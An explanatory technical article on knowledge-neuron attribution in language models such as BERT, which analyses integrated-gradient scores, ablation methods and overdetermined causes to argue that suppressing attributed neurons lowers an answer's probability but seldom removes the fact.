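# Why suppressing attributed neurons does not reliably remove a fact from a language model's output

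## Facts, neurons and attribution scores

An attribution score is a number that credits one component of a neural network with part of the network's output. Researchers compute these scores for language models to find out which components produce a given answer. For example, a language model will usually complete the sentence "The capital of Ireland is ___" with "Dublin", and an attribution method can rank the model's internal units by how much each contributed to that word. The top-ranking units are called knowledge neurons, and papers often describe them as the place where the model stores the fact. But when researchers test this by switching those neurons off, the model often still answers "Dublin", or does so once the question is reworded.

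### From a sentence to an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The original knowledge-neuron experiments used BERT, an early model from Google that is small by today's standards. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, gave it a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. They selected 15% of the tokens in each passage, replaced most of those with a mask token, and trained the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides. GPT-type models instead predict the next token from the words to the left. The difference matters little for the Irish sentence because its gap comes at the end.

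Each token position in the model has a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in the version called BERT-base. This vector is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum that starts as a code for the token. Every layer reads from the sum and adds its output, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it. This description leaves out a rescaling step, which changes little in the picture. Attention heads move information from one position to another, while MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. The vector at the gap starts with no information about Ireland, so attention heads have to bring that in from the other words before an MLP layer at the gap can use it.

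After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the gap by a large matrix, the unembedding matrix, and obtains one number per vocabulary token, its logit. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, this step is linear, so one can write the logits as a sum of contributions from the individual components. The softmax function then turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

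$$p(t)=\frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

In an invented example with only three possible tokens, Dublin has a logit of 9, Cork 7 and London 6. Their probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so Dublin is the top answer, meaning the token with the highest probability. If Dublin's logit is reduced by 1, its probability falls to 0.67, but it is still the top answer. If the logit is reduced by 2.5 instead, Cork becomes the top answer.

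Many papers report perplexity instead of probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct tokens. For a one-token answer with probability $p$, it is $1/p$, so probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 correspond to perplexities of 2 and 100.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

If one leaves out constant terms, the output of an MLP layer at one position is

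$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i\,v_i,\qquad m_i=f(x\cdot k_i)$$

where $x$ is the (rescaled) residual stream at that position and $f$ is a function that turns negative numbers into zero or something close to it. Each term of the sum is one MLP neuron. The neuron compares $x$ with a fixed pattern $k_i$; the result $m_i$ is its activation; and it adds a fixed vector $v_i$ to the residual stream in proportion to that activation. BERT-base has 3,072 such neurons in each of its 12 layers, 36,864 altogether.

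Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed treating $k_i$ as the key of a memory entry and $v_i$ as its value. "Feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, they collected the 25 text fragments that activated it most and asked graduate students in language processing what the fragments had in common. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. For example, a neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

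To interpret the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each $v_i$ by the output matrix, as though that neuron alone determined the answer, and noted which token scored highest. In the upper layers, this token matched the word that followed the fragment that most strongly activated the neuron in up to 3.5% of cases, which is low but well above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In the lower ten layers, the match rate was close to zero.

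The key-value picture makes it plausible that MLP neurons contribute to factual answers, but it gives much less reason to expect that one neuron, or four, carries a fact alone. The measurements of Geva and colleagues fit badly with the idea of a neuron whose key matches "capital of Ireland" and whose value promotes "Dublin". A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of examples the layer's top token differed from the top token of every neuron in it. When some neuron's top token did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases.

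### How Dai and colleagues select knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, built on the memory picture and looked for the neurons behind particular facts in BERT-base. They wrote each fact as a triple, such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin), and first collected several prompts that express it with the answer left blank. The prompts came from ParaRel, a set of 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations that Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. After dropping relations with fewer than four patterns, Dai and colleagues had 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts, about nine per fact.

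For each prompt $x$ they then score every MLP neuron, but only at the masked position, where the answer goes. Let $P_x(w)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter fixes the neuron's activation at $w$, and let $\bar w$ be the activation that the neuron has in an ordinary run. The attribution score is

$$\mathrm{Attr}=\bar w\int_0^1\frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha\;\approx\;\frac{\bar w}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\frac{\partial P_x\!\left(\tfrac{k}{20}\bar w\right)}{\partial w}$$

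The attribution method raises the neuron's activation from zero to its usual value in 20 steps and measures at each step how steeply the probability of "Dublin" changes. The score is the average of those slopes multiplied by the usual activation, so it adds up the change in the answer's probability along the way.

The method adapts integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) devised in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to attribute a network's output to its inputs. One of their examples shows why they don't just use the slope at the end point. Let $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, so $x$ made a difference. But the curve is flat after $x=1$, so a score based on the slope at $x=2$ would give $x$ no credit. Adding up slopes along the whole path avoids this problem. The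 path needs a starting point that represents absence, and Dai and colleagues use an activation of zero.

Scores restricted to the masked position miss any recall that happens at other positions. If BERT partly recalls Ireland's capital at the position of the word "Ireland", the neurons active there get no score for that contribution.

Dai and colleagues select neurons in two stages. For each prompt, they first keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score on that prompt. Some of these will relate to grammar or particular words, so they then keep only neurons that appear for a large enough share of the fact's prompts, on the hypothesis that different wordings of one fact draw on the same neurons. The required share starts at 70%, and they adjust it in steps of five percentage points until the facts of a relation have between two and five neurons on average. The overall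 average was 4.13. This small number is largely a product of the procedure, so it is not a finding that facts occupy only a handful of neurons.

For Ireland and Dublin, the method returned two neurons, number 2141 in layer 9 ($w^{(9)}_{2141}$) and number 1122 in layer 10 ($w^{(10)}_{1122}$). They seem to respond to the relation, not just to the two names. With "Dublin" masked, their average activation was 5.77 on the web sentence "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and 1.27 on a sentence praising Dublin as a destination in Ireland. It is less clear how specific such neurons are to a single fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations, so a fair part of what the method finds for Dublin may concern capitals in general.

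The open-source replication *knowledge neurons* extends the procedure beyond BERT to GPT-type models, where it scores neurons at the last position of the prompt. Its worked example for Paris also shows how much the result depends on the prompts, because it includes a sentence about where the Eiffel Tower stands among those about the capital of France. That is a different fact with the same answer. According to *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026), researchers have since used the same steps of scoring, selecting and intervening to look for neurons tied to social bias, particular languages and cultures.

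### What to put in a neuron's place

Experimenters intervene on a neuron by ablating it, which means running the model again with another value in place of the neuron's activation. They have to choose a replacement because a transformer has no null value for a component's output, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out. Zero ablation, or suppression, uses 0. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a sample of text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for instance, averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation uses the neuron's activation on a different, randomly drawn input.

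These interventions can test quite different things. If neuron 2141 averages 0.5 over ordinary text but reaches 6 on the Irish sentence and 5.8 on "The capital of France is ___", suppression removes the full 6, mean ablation removes 5.5, and resampling from the French sentence removes only 0.2. Resampling can therefore show only whether the neuron helps to tell Ireland from France. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve what is constant, whereas zero is an arbitrary value that may push the model into states it never normally enters.

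The objection to setting activations to zero is weaker here than usual. Dai and colleagues found that their knowledge neurons had an average activation of −0.018 on randomly sampled text, against 0.485 on text containing both entities of the fact. Because the average on random text is close to zero, suppression and mean ablation should have similar effects. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared zero and mean ablation on larger sets of neurons, selected by attribution for whole tasks. With one attribution method, the sets scored 0.49 for necessity under both ablations. With another, they scored 0.45 under mean ablation and 0.50 under zero ablation, though the gap was wider in two Llama models.

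The choice between zeros and resampled values matters far more when the experimenter keeps the selected components and ablates everything else, which tests whether the selected components are sufficient. In *Through the Looking Glass*, 33% of predictions survived when the other components were set to zero, but only 3% survived when they were replaced with resampled values. This is partly because zeroing also removes components that suppress the answer.

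### What it means to remove a fact

Someone who reports that an ablation removed the capital of Ireland from a model may mean any of four things.

The weakest claim is that "Dublin" now has a lower probability. Dai and colleagues report their suppression results this way, as an average fall of 29%. In the three-city example above, a 29% fall would take Dublin from 0.84 to 0.60, with Cork at 0.29, so the model would still answer "Dublin".

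A user would notice the suppression only if the model's top answer changed. Whether it changes depends on how far ahead that answer was as well as on what the neurons contributed, so the same loss of probability can displace an answer with a narrow lead but not one with a wide lead. Dublin can even gain probability and still lose first place if Cork gains more.

A stricter criterion requires the model to fail on every wording of the fact, including wordings in other languages. But even unmodified BERT is inconsistent across wordings. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-base gave the same answer to two paraphrases only 58.5% of the time. It got 63% of facts right on at least one wording, but only 27% right on all of them. A fair test therefore takes the wordings that the intact model answered correctly and checks whether it still answers any of them correctly after the ablation. *Behavioral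 Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) distinguishes behavioral forgetting, which is failure on one chosen set of questions, from the information being inaccessible by any of a specified range of means.

Finally, the information may be absent from the model altogether. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) gives this a formal definition. Let $Y$ be the answer to the question, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the removal procedure. The procedure has fully removed the information if and only if

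$$I(U(\theta),Y)=0$$

that is, if the weights after removal share no mutual information with the answer. Had Ireland's capital been Cork, and the training text said so, the weights left after removal would not be predictably different. (A model in that condition might still guess "Dublin" from general knowledge of Irish cities, so a correct answer does not quite prove that the fact survived.)

A wrong answer is poor evidence that a model lacks a fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model learned new facts one after another from repeated statements. For facts on which the model could no longer answer any test question, the statements still kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained in training. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases where a model's internal states rank the correct answer above all the wrong ones,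 but the model almost never produces it, even when a large number of answers are sampled.

### The inference from attribution to necessity

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) use the term "knowledge neuron thesis" for the view that a model recalls facts through its MLP weights, which act like a key-value memory. On this view, the weights store the fact, and changing the right ones gives control over the answer. Dai and colleagues also hypothesize that MLP layers store facts, but they describe their experimental results more cautiously, saying that the neurons "express" a fact and that their activation correlates with its expression.

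The claim that the neurons with the highest attribution scores for "Dublin" store the fact usually rests on the inference that they are necessary, meaning that the model no longer gives the answer without them. High scores would imply this if the model worked like a table with one row per fact, since deleting the row would delete the entry. But the model sums the contributions of thousands of neurons in a dozen layers, so necessity needs separate evidence. At the very least, suppressing the neurons has to change the top answer on prompts that the intact model got right, because a lower probability shows only that the neurons contribute. To support a claim about where the model stores the fact, and not just about how it completes one sentence, suppression has to remove the answer under the other wordings as well.

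## What an attribution score can and cannot say about necessity

Whether a neuron is necessary for an answer depends on what the model does without it. The score that Dai and colleagues define is an integral, but as printed, it equals the result of ablating a single neuron. However, they most likely ran a different version, which scales a whole layer of neurons at once and doesn't give the single-neuron ablation result.

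### The printed formula

Each value $P_x(w)$ in the formula comes from a run with one neuron's activation fixed at $w$. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) calls this a hard intervention. A constant replaces the rule that normally computes the activation, so nothing upstream affects the activation, but everything downstream still responds to it.

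Substituting $u=\alpha\bar w$ in the integral gives

$$\bar w\int_0^1\frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha=\int_0^{\bar w}\frac{dP_x(u)}{du}\,du=P_x(\bar w)-P_x(0)$$

The last step uses the fundamental theorem of calculus, which says that integrating a curve's slope between two points gives the difference in its height. $P_x(\bar w)$ is the answer's probability in an ordinary run, and $P_x(0)$ is its probability with only this neuron suppressed. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.84 in an ordinary run and 0.80 with neuron 2141 at zero, the neuron's score is 0.04, regardless of the curve's shape between those points. Subtracting the probabilities from these two runs gives the same score without computing any gradients.

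The score is therefore the neuron's total effect, which is the change in the output when later components can change in response. The direct effect is what the neuron adds with every other component held fixed. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which evaluates several ways of locating knowledge in a model, classes the method as intervention-based, and this is accurate for the printed formula.

Even so, a high score doesn't establish that a neuron is necessary. The score measures how much probability the answer loses when the neuron is suppressed, and the answer may still be the most likely one after that loss. Passing the selection threshold doesn't establish necessity either, because the threshold is 0.2 times the highest score on the prompt, so the top neuron always passes, however small its effect. If suppressing the top neuron lowers the probability of "Dublin" by only 0.01, every neuron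 whose suppression lowers it by more than 0.002 also passes.

### Scaling a whole layer at once

The running time that Dai and colleagues report is hard to reconcile with their printed formula. Computing a separate 20-step path for each of BERT-base's 36,864 MLP neurons on nine prompts would take about 6.6 million gradient computations per fact. To finish in the reported 13.3 seconds per fact on Tesla V100 processors, they would have had to run about half a million per second. If they instead scaled all 3,072 neurons of a layer together, one computation would give the slopes for the whole layer, and the total would fall to 2,160.

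Related work also suggests this. Dai and colleagues took inspiration from *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020), whose formula scales all the attention heads of a layer together. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) follows the code of the replication *knowledge neurons* and describes a path from a zero vector to the layer's full activation vector. Its method took 43 minutes to score every neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter model on one 80-token sequence. Zeroing the neurons one by one took 8.5 hours, so a separate 20-step path for each neuron would have taken at least 170 hours.

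Let $\bar{\mathbf w}$ be the vector of all activations in the layer at the scored position. The whole-layer score of neuron $i$ is

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i=\bar w_i\int_0^1\frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\bar{\mathbf w})}{\partial w_i}\,d\alpha,\qquad\text{with}\qquad\sum_i\mathrm{Attr}_i=P_x(\bar{\mathbf w})-P_x(\mathbf 0)$$

By the chain rule, the slope of the probability along the path is the sum of the neurons' slopes, each multiplied by that neuron's activation. The scores therefore add up to the probability lost by suppressing the whole layer at that position, a property called completeness. But each score is now a neuron's share of the layer's effect, calculated from slopes taken while the other 3,071 neurons are partly suppressed too. It no longer equals the effect of suppressing that neuron alone.

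There are good reasons to divide credit this way. The online essay *Interpretability* lists five requirements for an attribution method, including linearity and consistent results under a change of coordinates, and argues that only integrated gradients meets all five. But that argument is about dividing credit fairly, and a neuron can deserve credit for an output that would have occurred without it.

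The shares also depend on the integration path. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) defines a score called conductance, which scales the network's input from a baseline to its actual value and lets the hidden neurons change in response. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) reviews how this also amounts to integrating along a path through the hidden layer's activations, which usually differs from the straight line from zero.

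When one MLP layer is set to zero, the attention heads and the other eleven MLP layers still work, so the result is not a model without the fact. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) raises this objection to attribution methods for attention, which assume a neutral reference state even though other heads and residual pathways remain active in it. If "Dublin" still has a probability of 0.80 with the whole layer suppressed, the scores of all the neurons in the layer add up to 0.04.

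### Two toy cases

An example with two neurons in the same layer shows the difference between the two scores. Their activations $a$ and $b$ both equal 1, and they determine an output $y$ that stands in for the probability of the answer.

Suppose first that $y=\min(1,a+b)$, so either neuron alone can produce the full output. Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 while $b$ stays at 1 leaves $y$ at 1, so the one-neuron score of $a$ is 0. By symmetry, the score of $b$ is also 0. If both rise together, with $a=b=\alpha$, then $y=\min(1,2\alpha)$. The slope of $y$ with respect to $a$ is 1 until $\alpha=0.5$ and 0 after that, so the whole-layer score is 0.5 for each neuron.

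Now let $y=ab$, so the output is zero unless both neurons are active. Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 while $b$ stays at 1 raises $y$ from 0 to 1, so the one-neuron score for $a$ is 1, and the same holds for $b$. If both rise together, $y=\alpha^2$. The slope with respect to $a$ is then $b=\alpha$, which averages 0.5 over the path.

| | $y=\min(1,a+b)$ | $y=ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| One-neuron score of $a$ | 0 | 1 |
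| Whole-layer score of $a$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output with $a$ suppressed | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both suppressed | 0 | 0 |
| Output with only $a$ active | 1 | 0 |

The whole-layer score is 0.5 in both cases, although suppressing $a$ changes nothing in one and eliminates the output in the other. A researcher who takes 0.5 as a sign of necessity will be wrong about the minimum, where both neurons score 0.5 but either one alone can be suppressed without changing the output.

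The one-neuron score correctly measures the effect of suppressing each neuron by itself, but a neuron that scores 0 may still be involved. With the minimum, a researcher who keeps only high scorers would discard both neurons and never try suppressing them together, which is the only ablation that works. The scores of single neurons also don't add up to the effect of suppressing a set. They sum to 0 for the minimum and to 2 for the product, but suppressing both neurons lowers the output by exactly 1 in each case. Since Dai and colleagues suppress about four neurons at a time, even exact one-neuron scores wouldn't predict their result.

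The whole-layer score is nonzero for redundant neurons only if they are in the same layer. If $a$ is in layer 9 and $b$ in layer 10, and $b$ doesn't depend on $a$, scaling layer 9 leaves $b$ at 1, so both scores are again 0. This arrangement is plausible, since the two neurons that Dai and colleagues found for Dublin are in layers 9 and 10.

A real model can behave this way without a minimum function, because the softmax has a similar effect. Suppose that Dublin has a logit of 14, Cork 7 and London 6, and that two neurons in one layer each add 5 to Dublin's logit. Dublin's probability is 0.999. Without one of the neurons, its logit is 9 and its probability 0.84, so it is still the top answer. Without both, its logit is 4, its probability is 0.04, and Cork becomes the top answer. The one-neuron score is about 0.16 for each neuron, and the whole-layer score is 0.48. Neither neuron is necessary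 for the top answer, but the pair is, even though their contributions to the logit add.

### Scores further removed from ablation

Many methods skip the path to save time. The fastest gradient-based score multiplies a neuron's ordinary activation by the slope at that value. This predicts the effect of suppression by extending a straight line from that point to zero. One backward pass through the model gives the slopes for every neuron.

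The line can be badly wrong. In the example with Dublin's logit at 14, the slope of the probability with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, or about 0.00125. Each neuron adds 5 to the logit, so the line predicts that suppressing one neuron lowers the probability by about 0.006. The actual drop is about 25 times as large.

*AtP* (2024) studies this kind of approximation to activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. It identifies two situations in which the approximation misses components that matter. One is attention saturation, where a softmax over the token positions is so one-sided that its gradient is nearly zero. The paper proposes recomputing that softmax exactly and using gradients only from there on.

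The other is cancellation. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to Dublin's logit directly but also activates a later neuron that lowers it, and the effect through the later neuron is estimated from the slopes as −3. The predicted total is zero. If suppressing the first neuron actually weakens the later one only enough to raise the logit by 1, the logit still falls by 2 overall. To find such cases, *AtP* randomly drops parts of the backward pass so that opposing effects don't cancel every time. It also patches random subsets of the low-scoring components to estimate how much the approximation may still have missed.

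An attribution score can use output weights instead of gradients. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) multiplies each neuron's activation by how much its output vector raises the answer's logit, and treats the highest-scoring neurons as carriers of the fact. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, point out that raising the answer's logit doesn't necessarily raise its probability, because the softmax depends on differences between logits. In their example with four tokens, adding 3, 1, 1 and 1 to the logits has the same effect on the probabilities as adding 6, 4, 4 and 4.

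They therefore measure a change in log-probability. Let $r$ be the residual stream just before the MLP layer adds its output, $m_iv_i$ the vector that neuron $i$ adds, and $p(y\mid r)$ the probability of the answer $y$ when the unembedding matrix is applied directly to $r$. Their score is

$$\log p(y\mid r+m_iv_i)-\log p(y\mid r)$$

This score estimates the neuron's direct effect, measured partway through the model. It leaves out the other neurons in the same layer and everything that later layers do in response. A neuron that matters only because it activates another neuron may get no credit. Yu and Ananiadou call such neurons "query neurons" and look for them separately, by checking how strongly each neuron's output vector matches the key of a neuron that promotes the answer.

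That check establishes one link in a causal chain, but the first step in a chain doesn't necessarily affect the final answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling toward him, ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, suppressing a query neuron can barely change the answer even when that neuron strongly affects a second neuron, which in turn strongly affects the answer.

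Yu and Ananiadou used ablation to compare their score with seven others that need no gradients, including raw activation and the length of the output vector. They zeroed the parameters of each score's top ten neurons in GPT2-large and Llama-7B, and their own score produced the largest falls in the answer's rank and probability. This is a sensible way to choose between scores, but the model may not need the neurons that the best score selects.

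Raw activation is the least like ablation because it doesn't take the answer into account. A strongly active neuron may promote "Dublin", promote "Cork" or do something unrelated. Dai and colleagues used raw activation as their baseline. The neurons it selected had an average activation of 2.47 on text containing both entities of the fact and 2.24 on random text. On average, two facts with different relations shared 1.92 of their about four selected neurons. Many of these neurons seem to be active on almost any text.

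### Overdetermined causes

The problem with $\min(1,a+b)$ is an old one in the philosophy of causation. In 1973 David Lewis proposed that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would occur given C and would not occur without it. Suppression experiments apply the same test to neurons. Mueller describes a standard counterexample, a case of what philosophers call overdetermination. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the rocks hit it at the same moment, each hard enough to shatter it alone. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by Lewis's test the breaking depends on neither rock, though it would be odd to conclude that neither caused it.

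Lewis also counted C as a cause of E if a chain of dependent events links them, even when E does not depend on C directly. That extension handles some cases but not this one, because the last event in Suzy's chain, the shattering, does not depend on the event before it. The bottle would have shattered even if her rock had vanished in mid-air.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl relaxed the "but-for" test. Under their original definition, one may hold certain other variables at chosen values and then ask whether the effect depends on the candidate cause. If Billy's rock is held back, the bottle breaks if and only if Suzy throws, so her throw counts as a cause. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) contrasts this approach with the plain "but-for" test and notes that "overdetermining causes" usually means causes that are not necessary for the effect they contribute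 to.

The same reasoning applies to the toy neurons. With $b$ held at 0, the output depends entirely on $a$, so $a$ is a cause of the output even though suppressing $a$ alone does not change the output. A model may therefore still answer "Dublin" after a researcher suppresses a neuron that helps cause that answer.

Mueller describes how this could happen in a language model. One neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a third that predicts country names. When a question contains both kinds of term, either input may be enough to bring the third neuron close to its maximum. Suppressing one input then has little effect, although the two neurons detect different terms and their effects only happen to overlap on this question.

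Researchers are less certain how common this is in practice. In 2024 Mueller wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, and that components with the same effect often add to one another, so each still makes a measurable difference. Researchers had demonstrated preemption, where one cause keeps another from acting. For example, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, but Billy's would have broken it if hers had missed. A backup component that is inactive until another one fails works the same way, and scores computed from the intact model cannot detect it.

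Mueller's caveat matters less for necessity than for finding causes. A neuron is necessary only if removing it changes the top answer, so a fact can survive suppression even when the redundancy is inexact. In the example with Dublin's logit at 14, each neuron makes a measurable difference of about 0.16, so ablation would detect both. But the model still answers "Dublin" when either one is removed, because Dublin's lead is larger than the loss.

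The obvious remedy is to suppress sets of neurons instead of single ones, but there are too many sets to try them all. BERT-base has about 679 million pairs of MLP neurons and roughly 77 quadrillion sets of four. Mueller suggests using greedy search, which builds up a set step by step, and more varied inputs, on which the effects of overlapping neurons may differ.

### Removing and restoring

Mueller also suggests running the experiment in both directions. In one, the experimenter removes a component during a run in which the model gives the answer. If the answer disappears, the component was necessary in that run. In the other, the experimenter uses a prompt that doesn't produce the answer, such as one about France, and sets the component to the activation it had on the Irish prompt. If "Dublin" appears, the component was sufficient, at least with the rest of the model in the state produced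 by the French prompt.

The two toy cases respond in opposite ways to restoring and removing a neuron. For $\min(1,a+b)$, restoring $a$ when both neurons are at zero brings back the full output, but removing $a$ from the intact state changes nothing. For $ab$, restoring $a$ alone changes nothing, but removing it reduces the output to zero. A successful restoration is therefore no evidence that the component is necessary. Redundancy makes restoration easier and removal harder, because any one of several components is enough to produce the output.

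Some well-known evidence about where models store facts comes from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. The experimenter adds noise to the representation of the subject (here "Ireland") until the model loses the answer, then restores individual internal states to see which ones bring it back. A state that brings back "Dublin" carries enough information to produce it under those conditions, but other states may too.

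Dai and colleagues also doubled the activations of their knowledge neurons, which raised the probability of the correct answer by 31% on average. This test amplified the neurons rather than removing or restoring them. The neurons were already active and the rest of the model was already contributing to the answer, so the increase shows that they can make the answer more probable, but it doesn't show that they could produce it alone or that the model needs them.

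To find every component that contributes to a behavior, Mueller recommends keeping any component if removing it weakens the behavior or injecting its activation produces the behavior. This rule would keep both neurons in each toy case. But the resulting set mixes necessary components with dispensable ones, so researchers still have to suppress the whole set together before claiming that the model needs it.

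## Switching off attributed neurons and asking the same question

The most direct way to test a group of knowledge neurons is to set them all to zero, give the model the same prompt and see what it answers. Researchers have done this, or something close to it, with facts in BERT and GPT-type models, with points of English grammar, and with neurons that respond to particular people and places. In most of these tests, the probability of the correct answer falls. Few show that the model stops giving that answer, partly because several experimenters did not count how often the answer changed.

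### Suppression in BERT

For each fact, Dai and colleagues set the attributed neurons (about four) to zero and measured the percentage change in the probability of the correct answer. They averaged these changes within each relation, such as capitals or birthplaces. The probability fell consistently across relations, by 29.03% on average. Suppressing neurons chosen for their raw activation lowered it by only 1.47% on average, and for the relation between products and their developers the probability rose. Doubling the activations of these neurons lowered the probability by 1.27%, whereas doubling those of the attributed neurons raised it.

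This is good evidence that the attribution method finds neurons that contribute to the answer. If silencing any four highly active neurons had the same effect, silencing the most active ones should have caused a similar loss.

The average fall of 29% is weaker evidence about how many facts BERT lost. It could mean that every answer lost 29% of its probability, or that 29% of the answers lost all of theirs and the rest lost nothing. Dai and colleagues did not report how many answers changed in this experiment. They also don't mention excluding facts that BERT got wrong to begin with, where there was no correct answer to remove. They present the result as a proof of concept, and add that more neurons would need to be manipulated if a relation's neurons are more widely distributed.

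### Lost probability and lost answers

Suppose every answer does lose 29% of its probability. An answer that starts at 0.60 then falls to 0.60 × 0.71 = 0.426. If the runner-up starts at 0.15 and gains all of the lost 0.174, it reaches only 0.324, so the model still gives the original answer. If suppression lowers only the answer's logit, the softmax shares the lost probability among all the other tokens in proportion to their earlier probabilities, and the runner-up ends at about 0.215.

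More generally, let $p$ be the answer's probability, $q$ the runner-up's, and $c$ the fraction that the answer loses. If everything it loses goes to the runner-up, the answer stays first as long as

$$(1-c)\,p>q+c\,p,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q<(1-2c)\,p$$

With $c=0.29$, an answer survives even this worst case if its runner-up has less than 42% of its probability. On the other hand, a runner-up with more than 71% of the answer's probability takes first place without gaining anything. An answer at 0.30 with a rival at 0.25 falls to 0.213 and loses. Between 42% and 71%, the result depends on where the lost probability goes. (A rival could also gain at the expense of third tokens, since the suppressed neurons affect every logit. But an answer that starts above 0.71 keeps more than half of all the probability after a 29% cut, so nothing can overtake it.)

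The same percentage cut can also result from very different drops in the answer's logit. The table shows how far that logit has to fall to produce a 29% cut if all other logits stay the same.

| Probability before | Probability after | Fall in the answer's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.071 | 0.37 |
| 0.60 | 0.426 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.675 | 2.22 |

In the case of 0.60 against 0.15, the answer led by 1.39 in logits and lost 0.70, about half its lead. If BERT answers a fact with near certainty, the lead must shrink much more for the probability to fall by the same 29%, and the answer still ranks first afterward. An average percentage drop over thousands of facts is therefore a poor guide to how many answers changed, which has to be counted directly. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* comes closer to this standard by treating neurons as indispensable if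 suppressing them substantially lowers the model's accuracy, although it still finds its candidates with a score that approximates the loss of probability.

### Erasing a relation

Dai and colleagues also tried to erase four whole relations that often involve personal information. For each relation, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the knowledge neurons of its facts and set their value vectors to zero. This has the same effect as suppressing those neurons on every prompt and at every token position.

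They report the result as perplexity. The table adds its inverse, which is the geometric mean of the correct answers' probabilities.

| Erased relation | Perplexity before and after | Mean probability before and after | Perplexity of other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 | 0.07% → 0.03% | +1.1% |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 | 3.6% → 2.6% | +4.2% |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 | 0.04% → 0.02% | +4.3% |
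| Work location | 58 → 140 | 1.7% → 0.7% | +10.1% |

BERT handled citizenship better than any other relation, and its mean probability there fell by only about 27%. That's close to the 29% drop from suppressing four neurons per fact, though here the same 20 neurons were suppressed for every fact in the relation. Guessing evenly among 200 countries would give a perplexity of 200. Favoring the countries that are common answers would lower that figure, but a perplexity of 38.3 still suggests that BERT kept much of its information about people's citizenship.

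The perplexities for birthplaces and occupations roughly doubled, but on most of these prompts there was probably little knowledge to erase, because the intact model gave the correct answers a geometric mean probability below 0.1%. BERT may still have known a minority of these facts well, and we can't tell from the perplexities what happened to them.

Work location is the most favorable case for the method. The mean probability fell by 59%, but the perplexity of the other relations rose by 10.1%, the largest increase among the four cases.

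### Writing a new answer over the old one

In another experiment, Dai and colleagues tried to replace facts instead of deleting them. They sampled ten facts per relation that BERT had learned and chose a new answer of the same type for each, such as another city. They excluded neurons that at least 10% of the relation's facts shared, to protect those facts, and changed the value vectors of the remaining knowledge neurons as follows:

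$$v_i\;\leftarrow\;v_i-\mathbf t+8\,\mathbf t'$$

Here $\mathbf t$ and $\mathbf t'$ are the vectors that represent the old and new answers in BERT's vocabulary. For Ireland, the edited neurons would push the output away from "Dublin" and, eight times as strongly, toward "Cork".

Editing the attributed neurons changed BERT's answer in 48.5% of cases, and in 34.4% it changed to the intended one. Editing the same number of random neurons changed 4.7% of answers, none of them to the intended one. This experiment does count top answers, and it uses facts that BERT answered correctly before the edit. Although the edit went beyond suppression by making the neurons promote the intended answer, the old answer still ranked first slightly more than half the time.

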